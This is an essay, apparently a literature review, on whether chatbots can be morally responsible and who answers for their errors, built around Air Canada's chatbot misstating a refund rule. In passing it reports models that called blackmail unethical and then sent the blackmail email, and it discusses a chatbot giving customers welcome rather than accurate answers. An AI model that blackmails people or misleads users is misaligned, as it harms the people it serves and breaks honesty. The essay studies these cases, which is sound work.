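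But imitation could also mean that the model has learned general patterns in how people respond to moral facts. People who write about clerks and customers take a customer's possible loss seriously and ignore his laptop, so a good enough imitator would too. Such an imitator would give the same answers as a competent judge, so more tests of the same kind couldn't tell them apart. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes checking whether a model's judgements meet certain structural conditions before comparing them with human ones, but a model could learn that structure from human writing too.

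Someone who accepts that evaluation is assessment by a standard may reply that such an imitator does evaluate, because it picks out the customer's loss, gives it weight, and changes its answer because of it. On this view, it doesn't matter that the imitator learned to do this from people, since children do too. The claim that chatbots can't evaluate in this thin sense no longer seems defensible for recent models, even if they evaluate unevenly and are sometimes swayed by the order of a list. Premise 3 then has to rest on judgement, which also requires commitment to the verdict.

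Commitment is harder to measure, but behaviour can still be evidence for or against it. A chatbot with a commitment should keep to its verdict across different wordings and, within limits, when doing so interferes with its task. The models that called blackmail unethical and then sent the email failed that test. Even a model that passed might be imitating a person who keeps to her principles.

Intervening inside the network could help a little more. Sauter and Schirmer found directions in the activations of a small Llama model that corresponded to their three changes. Subtracting these directions could nearly cancel the shifts in the model's verdicts, and adding them could make the shifts larger. Researchers could look for a direction that corresponds to a single moral fact, such as a customer's reliance on the answer, and check whether subtracting it changes both the chatbot's choice and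 the reason it gives. If both changed together, the stated reason would be much less likely to have been made up afterwards, a possibility that none of the 69 surveyed papers examined.

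## Whether good moral judgement would be enough for responsibility

Suppose premise 3 is false, and a future chatbot changes its advice when a morally important fact changes, keeps to its verdict when that is inconvenient, and gives the reasons that really led to its choice. The four-step argument then fails, because it depends on chatbots being unable to judge, but its conclusion could still be true. Premise 2 makes the capacity to judge necessary for responsibility, which leaves open whether it is enough. Several philosophers think a machine would still lack something else that responsibility requires.

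### Feeling

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, connects moral agency with accountability. He counts dogs as agents because they do things, but not as rational agents, because only people can deliberate on reasons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, lists him among the philosophers who think that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If they are right, an unconscious chatbot could only appear to judge. That would be a reason to reinstate premise 3, rather than to add a requirement beyond good judgement.

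Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes a similar argument. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity and betray their friends without feeling anything, and she thinks algorithms resemble them in some tasks. In one example, a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. An agent must have felt some pleasure and pain, or its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. It needn't have felt every kind of pain, because someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

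Some of Véliz's case is out of date. She wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Users now give chatbots reasons in ordinary language, and the replies often change accordingly. She also worried that programmers could give a machine only proxies for morality, such as a rule against making people cry, which fails when a child needs a vaccination. A chatbot can explain why the vaccination is justified without anyone having written an exception for it. The approval of raters is also a proxy, though, so the worry hasn't disappeared. Her point about pain doesn't depend on how capable the machine is.

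Semler replies to Véliz by distinguishing two kinds of consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if it feels like something to be in it, and access conscious if its content is available for uses such as reasoning and memory. Semler thinks moral agency requires only access consciousness. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard usually doesn't either. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without sentiment. Semler answers that a popular modern version of Hume's theory defines a desire by how it works with beliefs to produce action, so an agent without phenomenal consciousness could want other people to be well off.

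Semler treats moral understanding similarly. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, she describes it as a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. A being that had never felt pain could still know how pain changes behaviour, that people want it to stop and that causing it is bad. Semler adds that people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though they can't imagine what the octopus feels.

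The octopus example doesn't settle much, because people who think about an octopus's pain have all felt pain themselves. Semler concedes that the people in her examples are conscious, and that her claim is partly speculative because nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness. Her better argument involves a zombie that injures someone, explains correctly why this was wrong, and offers compensation. She asks what a little felt pain in the zombie's past would add that could make it responsible.

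Véliz's answer fits the case of stepping on someone's foot better than the case of Moffatt's refund. To see why it was wrong to mislead Moffatt, a chatbot would have to understand that customers rely on its answers and don't want to lose money, and having felt pain seems to help little with that. Véliz could reply that losing money matters because it makes someone's life go worse, and that a being whose own life has never gone well or badly can't grasp what this means. Whether she is right depends on whether a being that has never minded anything could treat another person's loss as a reason just by knowing the facts about it. Better test results wouldn't settle this, but if chatbots kept succeeding in unfamiliar situations, her prediction that unfeeling machines will fail in them would become less plausible.

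### Companies as a precedent

People hold companies responsible even though a company as such doesn't feel anything. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that a group can form judgements that differ from those of its members. Suppose three managers vote on whether their airline owes a customer a refund. They agree that it does if its reply misled him and it was reasonable for him to rely on it.

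| | The reply misled him | Relying on it was reasonable | A refund is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent, although each manager is consistent. If the airline lets the votes on the first two questions decide the third, it will conclude that a refund is due. That judgement belongs to the airline in the sense that it came from the airline's procedure and two of the three managers reject it.

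List (2021) compares AI systems to companies. Both are non-human agents with goals, and he tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might be responsible moral agents under certain conditions. He thinks AI systems might deserve a stronger moral status if they ever became conscious. So for List, a system could be responsible without being conscious, and consciousness would mainly affect what people owe it.

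But as Semler notes, a company has conscious members. The managers know what it is like to be short of money or to get the runaround from customer service, and the airline can draw on this in its decisions. The precedent shows that a responsible agent needn't have feelings of its own, but not that it could exist if no part of it had feelings. A chatbot's connection to feeling is more distant, because it has only learned from the writing of people who had feelings. The precedent is also disputed. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on Michael Tomasello's research, of how individuals coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist. If a company is only people acting together, its responsibility is theirs, and the comparison doesn't support the claim that chatbots can be responsible.

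### Resentment and punishment

Even if Semler is right about judgement, blame may require feeling in another way. Strawson pointed out that if someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you would resent only the contempt. Reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude respond to the goodwill or ill will that others show us. Indignation is resentment on behalf of someone else, and guilt is directed at oneself.

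Strawson distinguished two ways resentment can be misplaced. The person may have an excuse, such as having been pushed, but he remains someone we could resent on another occasion. Or he may be a small child or severely deranged, in which case we take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him instead of taking offence. Most people take this attitude to a chatbot that gives a bad answer. They rephrase the question, report the fault or try another product.

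Some users get angry at chatbots or thank them. Strawson's followers usually ask whether such attitudes are appropriate, not only whether people have them. Otherwise, enough angry users could make a chatbot responsible. For Wallace, whether an attitude is appropriate depends on the capacities of its target, which the chatbot in this thought experiment may have. But people who resent someone also seem to want a response from him. A person who takes a complaint seriously usually feels bad about what he did, whereas a chatbot might accept the complaint, correct its answer and feel nothing. Semler acknowledges that her argument won't persuade people who, like Strawson, put emotions at the centre of responsibility.

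*Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) is about autonomous weapons, but its argument about punishment applies to any machine. To hold an agent morally responsible is to think that praise or blame, and therefore reward or punishment, would be appropriate, so it must at least be possible to imagine punishing that agent. People could lock a robot up, damage it, or dock its wages if it had any. Sparrow thinks that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. Friction in its gears, for example, wouldn't satisfy a victim's grieving family. People would also have to feel that they had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent.

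A machine that met this standard would be what Sparrow calls a moral person, and would deserve human concern. Armies want robots so that they needn't risk soldiers' lives, but such a robot would itself be a soldier whose death mattered. In Sparrow's view, any responsible machine would therefore also be a moral patient. Semler, by contrast, allows for an unconscious moral agent that nobody can wrong.

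Sparrow's first step, from blame to punishment, is open to doubt. People blame a friend for forgetting a birthday without thinking that anyone should punish her. Sparrow can reply that punishment must still be conceivable, as it is with a friend. His condition that the one punished must suffer is harder to defend, because courts fine companies. A fine takes money the company would have used, and it can change the company's conduct even if no employee suffers. Anyone who counts this as punishment can't require the one punished to feel it. The alternative is to say that companies aren't responsible either, or that their members' suffering meets the condition.

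We could also give up punishment and keep other parts of responsibility. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes human guilt as partly an error-correcting mechanism triggered by blame and criticism, and predicts that socially useful robots will need a machine version of it. Véliz thinks locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because the robot doesn't value its freedom. She may be right about the cell even if robots need some way to learn from criticism.

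Some corrections, however, have nothing to do with responsibility. An engineer who retrains a chatbot to stop it giving a false reply is repairing it, as a mechanic repairs a brake. But if Moffatt had told the chatbot that its linked page contradicted its reply, and it had reread the page, withdrawn the claim and explained its mistake, he would have corrected it by giving it a reason. If its explanation reflected what had actually happened, the chatbot would be answerable for its reply in a modest sense, even if nobody could fairly sanction it. Someone who holds this view accepts the conclusion of the four-step argument, which is about blame, but thinks a chatbot can be more responsible than a brake.

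The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that before language models existed, anything that could give reasons could also be held to account, so nobody had to check whether the two always went together. A reader replied that they don't, because a language model can't make amends, pay a penalty or be compelled to do anything. With the right tools, a chatbot could have refunded Moffatt the $650.88, but it would have used Air Canada's money. To make amends itself, it would need something of its own to give up.

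### Values that someone else installed

Developers decide what a chatbot should care about and train it until it behaves as if it cares. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that this would prevent robots from being responsible even if they had every capacity that moral agency requires. Their earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), attributes the problem to robots' "history as products of engineering". Both papers rely on Alfred Mele's view that people's autonomy depends partly on how they acquired their values.

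In Mele's best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has gradually come to value her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is more relaxed until their dean has psychologists secretly brainwash her, and she wakes up with Ann's values. From then on, the two women make the same choices for the same reasons. Mele thinks Ann's devotion to work is autonomous and Beth's isn't, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's own control over what she values. A test of their present abilities wouldn't reveal this difference.

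A later example of Mele's is closer to the chatbot's position than Beth's case is, because training doesn't replace values that a chatbot already had and could have defended. In this example, the goddess Diana designs a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie deliberates like anyone else and then does what she planned. Some people conclude that Ernie isn't responsible. Fischer and others answer that he can be as responsible as anyone else, because Diana's plan doesn't change how he reasons or acts.

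Diana planned the act itself, but no developer planned for a chatbot to mislead Moffatt. Suppose the chatbot misled him because training on people's ratings had made it prefer welcome answers to accurate ones. Nobody wanted this preference, and it resembles a bad habit that a child picks up from her parents more than an instruction from Diana. The comparison with manipulation fits better when a chatbot does something its developers intended, such as steering customers away from refunds.

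An obvious difficulty for Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is that nobody chooses their genes, parents or first moral lessons. In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy argues that genes, environment and randomness determine what people do, just as weights, input text and randomness determine what a language model does. On this view, language models have about as much free will as people. A badly trained model might be less accountable, as a person with a terrible childhood might be.

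The parallel between parents and developers leaves out how much control developers have. Developers can train many versions of a chatbot, keep the one they like best and delete the others. Parents have no such control over a child, who will argue with them by adolescence. But if too much control undermines responsibility, chatbots from careless developers would be more responsible for what they do than chatbots from careful ones, which is hard to believe.

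A more plausible difference between people and chatbots is what happens after they acquire their values. A person lives with the values she was taught, finds that some serve her badly, and revises them. She has to use other values she was taught to do this, but after thirty years people reasonably treat the result as hers. A chatbot whose weights stay fixed has the same values after a year of conversations as on the first day. A chatbot that kept what it learned and revised its priorities over many years would have more of the kind of history that makes people's values their own, and Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would count less against it.

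### The model, the conversation and the character

Blame also needs a target that lasts long enough to receive it. This is rarely a problem with people, because one body, one set of memories and one character usually go together. In a chatbot these can be separate, and there are at least three candidates for the target of blame.

The first candidate for blame is the model. Something in its weights probably caused the false reply, so if blame is supposed to improve later conduct, it has to affect the model somehow. But the model serves many customers at once. If it misleads 630 out of a thousand, we can criticise it for being generally unreliable, whereas Moffatt's complaint was about one reply.

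timfduffy leans towards the single running copy, which for a plain chatbot means the conversation. The comparison here is with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps splitting into branches that contain different versions of each person. timfduffy would accept responsibility for what a version in a very similar branch did, but not for a version whose branch had split off long ago. This may actually count against choosing the conversation. Versions of a person that separated twenty years ago have had very different lives, while two copies of an airline's chatbot have the same weights and differ only by a few minutes of text.

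A better reason to choose the conversation is that only it brought together Moffatt's question and the reasons for answering it one way or another, and only there could he have asked for an explanation that drew on what had happened. But conversations end, and although an engineer could reload the transcript months later and let him continue, the engineer could just as easily load two copies. It would then be unclear which copy owed him an apology.

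The third candidate is the character, the helpful assistant with its usual manner and priorities. Users mean this character when they call a chatbot honest or evasive. If we attribute an act to whoever's values it expresses, the character seems the natural choice. The character may also survive when the developers replace the model. On Shanahan's role-play account, though, blaming the character for misleading a customer is like blaming Iago for deceiving Othello. Fine-tuning may weaken this objection by making the character more stable, but that would also leave less reason to distinguish the character from the model.

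A chatbot might still bear responsibility over time. Companies remain responsible even as their staff, offices and products change, partly because the law gives them a name, accounts and records. Developers could similarly build a system with a lasting memory, a single running copy and resources of its own. The problem therefore lies in how companies currently build and sell chatbots, and a different design could remove it.

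### Arguments in favour

Some writers think language models already meet the conditions for moral agency, at least to a degree. *Moral Agency in Silico*, by Morgan Porter, starts from Dennett's view that free will is compatible with determinism and consists in responding to reasons. Porter set the temperature to zero, so that a model would give the same answer to the same prompt, and presented moral dilemmas that added a personal relationship or social pressure. Porter tested whether the model weighed its options, kept to its values, changed its judgement for new reasons, and noticed and resolved inconsistencies. Porter concludes that language models show features of moral agency and a functional form of free will.

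Porter's test is too easy to pass. The hypothesis would be false if the model's decisions never changed, so a model that gave in to any pressure would pass. But giving in to social pressure can be a failure to respond to moral reasons, as when a clerk approves a false answer because her colleagues want her to. Porter also counts consistency as evidence of the model's values and change as evidence of its responsiveness, so almost any mixture of the two can count in the model's favour unless someone specifies beforehand which changes are justified. Finally, Porter defines noticing inconsistencies partly as psychological discomfort, although the paper describes language models as lacking consciousness.

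timfduffy's case is more practical. Language models take reasons into account, and holding an agent responsible is justified partly by whether it leads the agent to act well. The post therefore recommends telling models that they are moral agents, but opposes using responsibility to justify rewards and punishments, because it is better for a model to want to be good than to behave well for an incentive. This resembles Strawson's point that parents treat young children as slightly more responsible than they are. Such treatment may work, but its success would show only that it is useful to treat a chatbot as responsible. To show that the chatbot deserves blame would take a further argument, and timfduffy gives desert less weight.

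Semler's defence of unconscious moral agents doesn't extend to current systems. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, she argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, but that existing ones don't act intentionally, because they have no mental states, and have only minimal amounts of the moral competence they would need. She completed the thesis in January 2025, before the most encouraging experiments on moral sensitivity. She also distinguishes beings whose acts can be morally wrong from beings who can be responsible for such acts. A more advanced chatbot that misled a customer might therefore be acting wrongly without being to blame.

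### Asking a different question

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) want to set much of this debate aside. They find it conceptually confused and of little practical use because it is stuck between people who think moral agency requires mental states and people who look only at function. They propose asking instead how far machines should be included in human practices that normally presuppose responsible participants. For example, an airline might have its chatbot explain its replies to customers and withdraw mistakes, but not let it decide disputed refunds or take the blame for them.

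Véliz finds proposals of this kind unsatisfying. People care whether machines are moral agents because the answer affects how people should act. If machines aren't moral agents, someone else has to take responsibility for what they do, and if they are, people would have to treat them accordingly. Behdadi and Munthe can agree that these practical matters are important, since they want to start from them. But it is hard to decide whether to ask a chatbot for explanations without knowing whether its explanations have anything to do with its choices. They would therefore still have to ask about capacities, though more specific ones, and different practices may require different capacities.

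In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) asks when people can trust a language model with morally important tasks. He assumes that such models aren't moral agents and sets responsibility aside. His ten criteria include whether a model's behaviour generally matches accepted moral principles, whether it adjusts to the context and whether people can correct it. He illustrates the criteria with a self-driving public bus.

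Another of Brophy's criteria is partial transparency. He allows a model to make up its explanation after the decision, as long as the explanation is a sound justification. He calls this "sound confabulation". Such an explanation may be enough when the airline wants to know whether a reply was acceptable. It isn't enough for answerability, because someone who asks a clerk why she gave false advice wants to know her actual reason, even if a better one exists. A chatbot could therefore do well on Brophy's criteria and still not be answerable.

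*Asymmetric Communication* separates responsibility from capacities more fully than either proposal does. On its account, standing depends on having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker. No behavioural test can show that a chatbot has such a position, just as no test of legal knowledge can show that someone is a judge. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

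That makes its conclusion less permanent than its abstract suggests, according to which human–machine communication is one-sided however capable the machine is. If institutions could change this, they would need grounds for deciding which machines to admit, and the obvious grounds are the machines' capacities. Making responsibility depend entirely on recognition is also dangerous. Societies that kept slaves often refused to recognise them as full participants in public life, but enslaved people were still responsible agents, as Véliz also says. Their owners were wrong about them, which was possible only because there was something about the enslaved people themselves that the owners ought to have recognised.

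## Who is responsible for what a chatbot causes

If the four-step argument succeeds, the chatbot that misled Moffatt is not to blame. It does not follow that a person or a company is to blame instead, because the premises are only about chatbots. People deserve blame for their own failings, and it may be that nobody involved failed in any way that mattered. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, mentions a storm that destroys someone's home after everybody has made all reasonable efforts to limit the damage. Nobody is responsible for the loss, though the owner may look for someone to hold responsible.

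A false reply differs from a storm because people built the chatbot and a company chose to use it. Whether any of them is responsible for the reply depends on what they knew and could control.

### Control and knowledge

People have traditionally held a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible for the harm it does. If a driver hits a cyclist, we blame the driver, unless the brakes failed, in which case we may blame the manufacturer. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this practice fails for machines that learn, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what they will do. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* summarizes his reasoning, people are culpable for a bad event only if they could to some extent predict and control it.

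In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes one of Matthias's examples. A lift that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it was sold, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but no one is an appropriate target.

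Da Silva reports a more exact definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a gap if something that is only a minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a person who did the same thing would have been. A clerk who carelessly gave Moffatt the same advice would have been responsible for it. So if a modern chatbot is at least a minimal agent, there is a gap unless the developer, the airline or Moffatt himself was responsible.

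The developer could have trained the model to answer "I don't know" more readily. Its engineers didn't know Air Canada's refund rule and couldn't have foreseen this reply to this customer, but they did know that language models sometimes generate rules that don't exist. The airline had more control and knew its own rule. It could have put the policy page into the script, tested the chatbot on refund questions or sent those questions to a clerk. Moffatt controlled only his question, and he asked it because he didn't know the rule. He could have opened the linked page, but he had little reason to suspect that the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's website. A user who knowingly badgered a chatbot into promising a refund so that he could hold the airline to it might deserve blame.

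Nobody at the airline could have predicted that Moffatt in particular would get a false reply, but an airline that knows its chatbot's error rate can predict that somebody will. Suppose the chatbot misstates the refund rules in 0.6% of its replies, and that the errors are independent. The chance that a thousand replies are all correct is then 0.994 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.2%. If the airline doesn't know the error rate because it never ran any tests, its ignorance doesn't excuse it.

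Matthias conceded that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but called this "a different point". Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) treat it as central in *Artificial agents*. They compare it to a man who is too drunk to control what he does but could have prevented the harm while he was sober. He is indirectly to blame, and so are people who release a machine they had good reason to think would cause harm.

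Matthias's argument is also weaker for most chatbots than for the lift, because the lift changed after it was sold, whereas a chatbot's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use. The airline can therefore test the same model that its customers will talk to, although tests can't rule out every error. If 50,000 test replies contain no mistakes and the test questions resemble the real ones, the airline can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.006%. That could still mean up to 60 false replies in the next million. If Moffatt had received one of them from an airline that had tested its chatbot this thoroughly, it would be hard to call anyone careless.

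### Whether such a case is a gap or an accident

Daniel Tigard denies that such a case leaves a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises his argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace responsibility for what a machine did back to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fit target of blame either, then it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, and there is still no gap.

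Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. Yet blame hardly seems fitting if neither the machine nor anyone else is a fit target for it. Da Silva's definition avoids this problem because it requires only a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the responsibility that people firmly intuit should be assigned. Such a mismatch could well exist, but the intuitions may be mistaken.

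The careful airline example supports Tigard. The more precautions we imagine the airline taking, the more the false reply looks like an accident, and the less natural it is to insist that someone is to blame. But Moffatt would still have lost his money and would still want an explanation. Da Silva notes Tigard's suggestion that other practices, such as giving reasons, can meet some of the needs that lead people to look for someone to blame. They can't meet all of those needs, because an explanation wouldn't return Moffatt's money.

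Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would replace the debate with one about "control gaps". A machine has a control gap if it has causal control over something without the moral control it should have or at least imitate. Moral control, as they use the term, is roughly Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. A chatbot that answers refund questions influences how customers spend their money. If premise 3 is true and the chatbot can't judge what it tells them, the people who deploy it have a duty to close the gap beforehand. They might do this through human supervision or safety engineering, for instance by having the chatbot quote the policy page word for word. Premise 3 is then a reason for the airline to take precautions, as well as a reason not to blame the chatbot afterwards.

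### Too many responsible people

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the trouble with AI is that too many people are responsible. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and of the care he took. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is strictly answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

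Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't take them, that same reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. For the lorry driver, answering the parents' questions is part of the next best thing.

Many people could owe Moffatt an answer in this sense. Suppose the developer trained its model to sound confident, the airline left the policy page out of the script, and the false reply wouldn't have happened without both decisions. Kiener holds that everyone who contributed is answerable for the whole outcome. Those who contributed less may have a less pressing duty to answer, but they still have one. A firm with a backup chatbot that would have made the same mistake is not answerable, because its chatbot never replied.

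Too many people are involved to hold them all answerable, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. He suggests that someone can volunteer, which lets others hold that person answerable without injustice. In Moffatt's case, however, it doesn't seem arbitrary to start with the airline, because it put the chatbot on its own website to tell customers about its rules. Kiener's worry applies better to a free model that thousands of companies have modified and passed on.

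Scanlon, Smith and Shoemaker think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. Kiener drops this requirement and doesn't require fault in the particular case. But on his account, contributing to a harm probably isn't enough to make a chatbot answerable for it. The chatbot would also need an obligation to guard against the harm, and it is doubtful that a being unable to grasp an obligation can have one. So Kiener's account probably still requires a capacity like the one in premise 2.

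Someone may object that being answerable for harm isn't the same as being to blame for it, so there can still be harm that no one is to blame for. Kiener replies that his opponents must explain why blame is needed once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, and he allows blame when their answers reveal a fault. This is a good reply for honest mistakes, but it is less convincing for a company that answers every complaint politely and changes nothing.

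### Many hands and one company

Llorca Albareda (2024) argues in *Uncovering the Gap* that the responsibility gap is an old problem in a new setting. Which old problem it is depends on what kind of agents AI systems are. If they are moral agents who can bear responsibility, the debate about them belongs with the one about responsible groups, such as companies. If they are moral agents without responsibility, as Floridi and Sanders hold, or not moral agents at all, as Johnson holds, then the gap is a case of the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to identify who is responsible. So if the four-step argument succeeds, we are left with the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda thinks AI still adds something to this problem, because people now also have to take responsibility for huge sets of training data and for the criteria used in training,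 and because there are so many AI systems.

Da Silva doubts that responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands always occur together, because a gap may need only a few people. If the three managers had voted on three questions about the refund instead of two, they could have reached a decision that all of them opposed. Someone wronged by that decision couldn't easily blame any of them.

Blaming the group itself may solve this problem. Da Silva also discusses a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company's routines were extremely sloppy, but the courts didn't find any individual enough at fault to punish as severely as the disaster seemed to deserve. If companies can be responsible agents, as List and Pettit argue, the ferry company could deserve blame that none of its employees deserved. The same may be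 true of Air Canada, even if each employee who worked on its chatbot made only a small mistake. *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations* (Constantinescu and Kaptein, 2025) argues that language models make the problem of many hands worse, and that we have to look for responsibility at several levels, in organisations as well as in the people who work for them.

Even then, a victim needs someone who can answer to them. Vallor and Vierkant point out in *Find the Gap* that the people who work around an autonomous system are rarely in the right position to do this. Moffatt reached an employee who admitted the mistake, but the admission didn't get him the refund.

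### Promises that nobody made

Chatbots seem to make statements and promises, and Löhr thinks this creates another gap in responsibility. If a neighbour promises to mow your lawn, he owes it to you, and you can complain to him in a way that a stranger can't. Löhr imagines a home assistant called Alexa 2.0 that adapts to its owner over a year. It promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, but doesn't. Amazon can check that the program works, but it can't explain why the assistant failed, and it warned buyers that the assistant would need time to learn. Löhr concludes that no person or company is responsible for the broken promise, and the assistant doesn't seem capable of being responsible either. So either chatbots don't really make promises or statements, or people need a broader concept of responsibility that covers chatbots. Löhr prefers the broader concept.

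The proxy account, on which the company is the speaker, would avoid this choice. Löhr accepts that account for purchases. If the assistant orders chocolate and socks arrive instead, Amazon owes the customer an apology. Only the airline could grant Moffatt's refund, so that case is like the chocolate order and isn't an example of Löhr's gap.

Löhr's argument works better for casual remarks, such as a false statement that the sun is shining, for which it would be odd to blame Amazon. But weather apps also get the weather wrong, and people aren't puzzled that no one broke a commitment. Löhr could answer that people don't hold conversations with a weather app. That may explain why users expect a chatbot to stand by what it says, but it doesn't show that anyone is committed to it. His argument also relies on the device continuing to learn after it is sold, as Matthias's lift did, so the argument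 is weaker for a chatbot with fixed weights.

### Credit for good advice

Chatbots also do good, but the people who use them earn credit for that less easily than they earn blame for harm. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) point out that carelessness is enough for blame, while credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. Suppose an airline clerk pastes a chatbot's answer into an email without reading it. She is to blame for sending it if it is false, but she deserves hardly any credit if it is true and saves the customer a thousand dollars. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that people whose job is to supervise such systems will be blamed for failures but have few achievements of their own.

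The asymmetry concerns people who use generated text. When a chatbot answers a customer well with no clerk involved, the engineers who worked hard to make it reliable can still take some credit for its general quality. Perhaps nobody deserves credit for the particular reply, but that seems less troubling than a harm that nobody is responsible for, because the customer has no complaint.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues also write that language models "cannot assess the quality of the information they use", citing Shanahan's 2022 preprint. This claim is close to premise 3, but it goes beyond what Shanahan argued about systems that consult outside sources, and later experiments make it doubtful as a general claim. The asymmetry doesn't depend on it, though, because a clerk who sends an answer without reading it is careless however good the model is.

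Academic journals have had to apply these ideas to authorship. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think a language model arguably meets two of the four criteria that medical journal editors use for authorship, by contributing to the research and by drafting the text. It can't be accountable for the result, which is why *Nature* and *Science* don't accept models as authors. Levy (2024) rejects that reason in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in a preprint, *Authorship without writing*, that a person can under certain conditions be the author of a paper that a model wrote, much as a senior researcher can be an author of a paper that others drafted. If they are right, people can earn credit by directing and checking a text, and the asymmetry is smaller than it first seemed.

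### Shifting the blame

Others share Freire and colleagues' worry that companies will blame their AI "agents". An article on AIhub argues that calling a system a moral agent because it can work independently gives people a way to deflect responsibility. Companies can also shift blame onto the public. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, published by Tech Policy Press, compares this to the focus on individual lifestyles in the climate change debate.

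Denying that chatbots are agents can also obscure responsibility. A company that calls its chatbot "only a tool" may be hinting that the customer used it badly. The phrase also makes it sound as if someone at the company chose the false words. Nobody did, but people there did choose to let a system write replies that no employee would read. An investigator therefore has to examine both what the system did and who gave it that task. Dai proposes viewing AI as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting goals decide what to build. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly traces responsibility gaps to the way people structure delegation. These approaches direct attention to managers and engineers, but they can overlook choices that no person made, such as an AI agent's choice of a nine-hour layover to get a cheaper fare.

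Both worries are reasonable, but blaming one party doesn't have to reduce another's blame, although people who argue about a chatbot's agency often assume it does. An employer who tells a clerk to lie is no less to blame because the clerk is also to blame. Deciding whether Air Canada's chatbot was a moral agent wouldn't have settled whether the airline was to blame, which depends mainly on what its own people knew and could control. Matthias has come to stress the power of companies. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

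### Liability in late 2026

The law sometimes assigns liability in ways that seem morally unjust. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* describes cases where no one is liable, where the wrong person is liable (often the nearest human operator), and where those responsible escape liability because there are so many possible defendants or sets of rules.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. They may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation, claim that the harm was unforeseeable or point to other people's share of the fault, so the statute doesn't make a company liable for everything its chatbot writes. The foreseeability argument is a version of Matthias's knowledge condition. A judge can apply the law without deciding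 whether a chatbot is any kind of agent.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. This strict liability is harsher than Kiener's strict answerability, because a company that proves it took every care may clear itself of moral blame but still has to pay. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale, so the maker of Matthias's lift couldn't avoid liability just by showing that the lift had changed its own settings. It might do so by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific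 knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict that defence. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which AIhub sees as part of a wider retreat from regulation.

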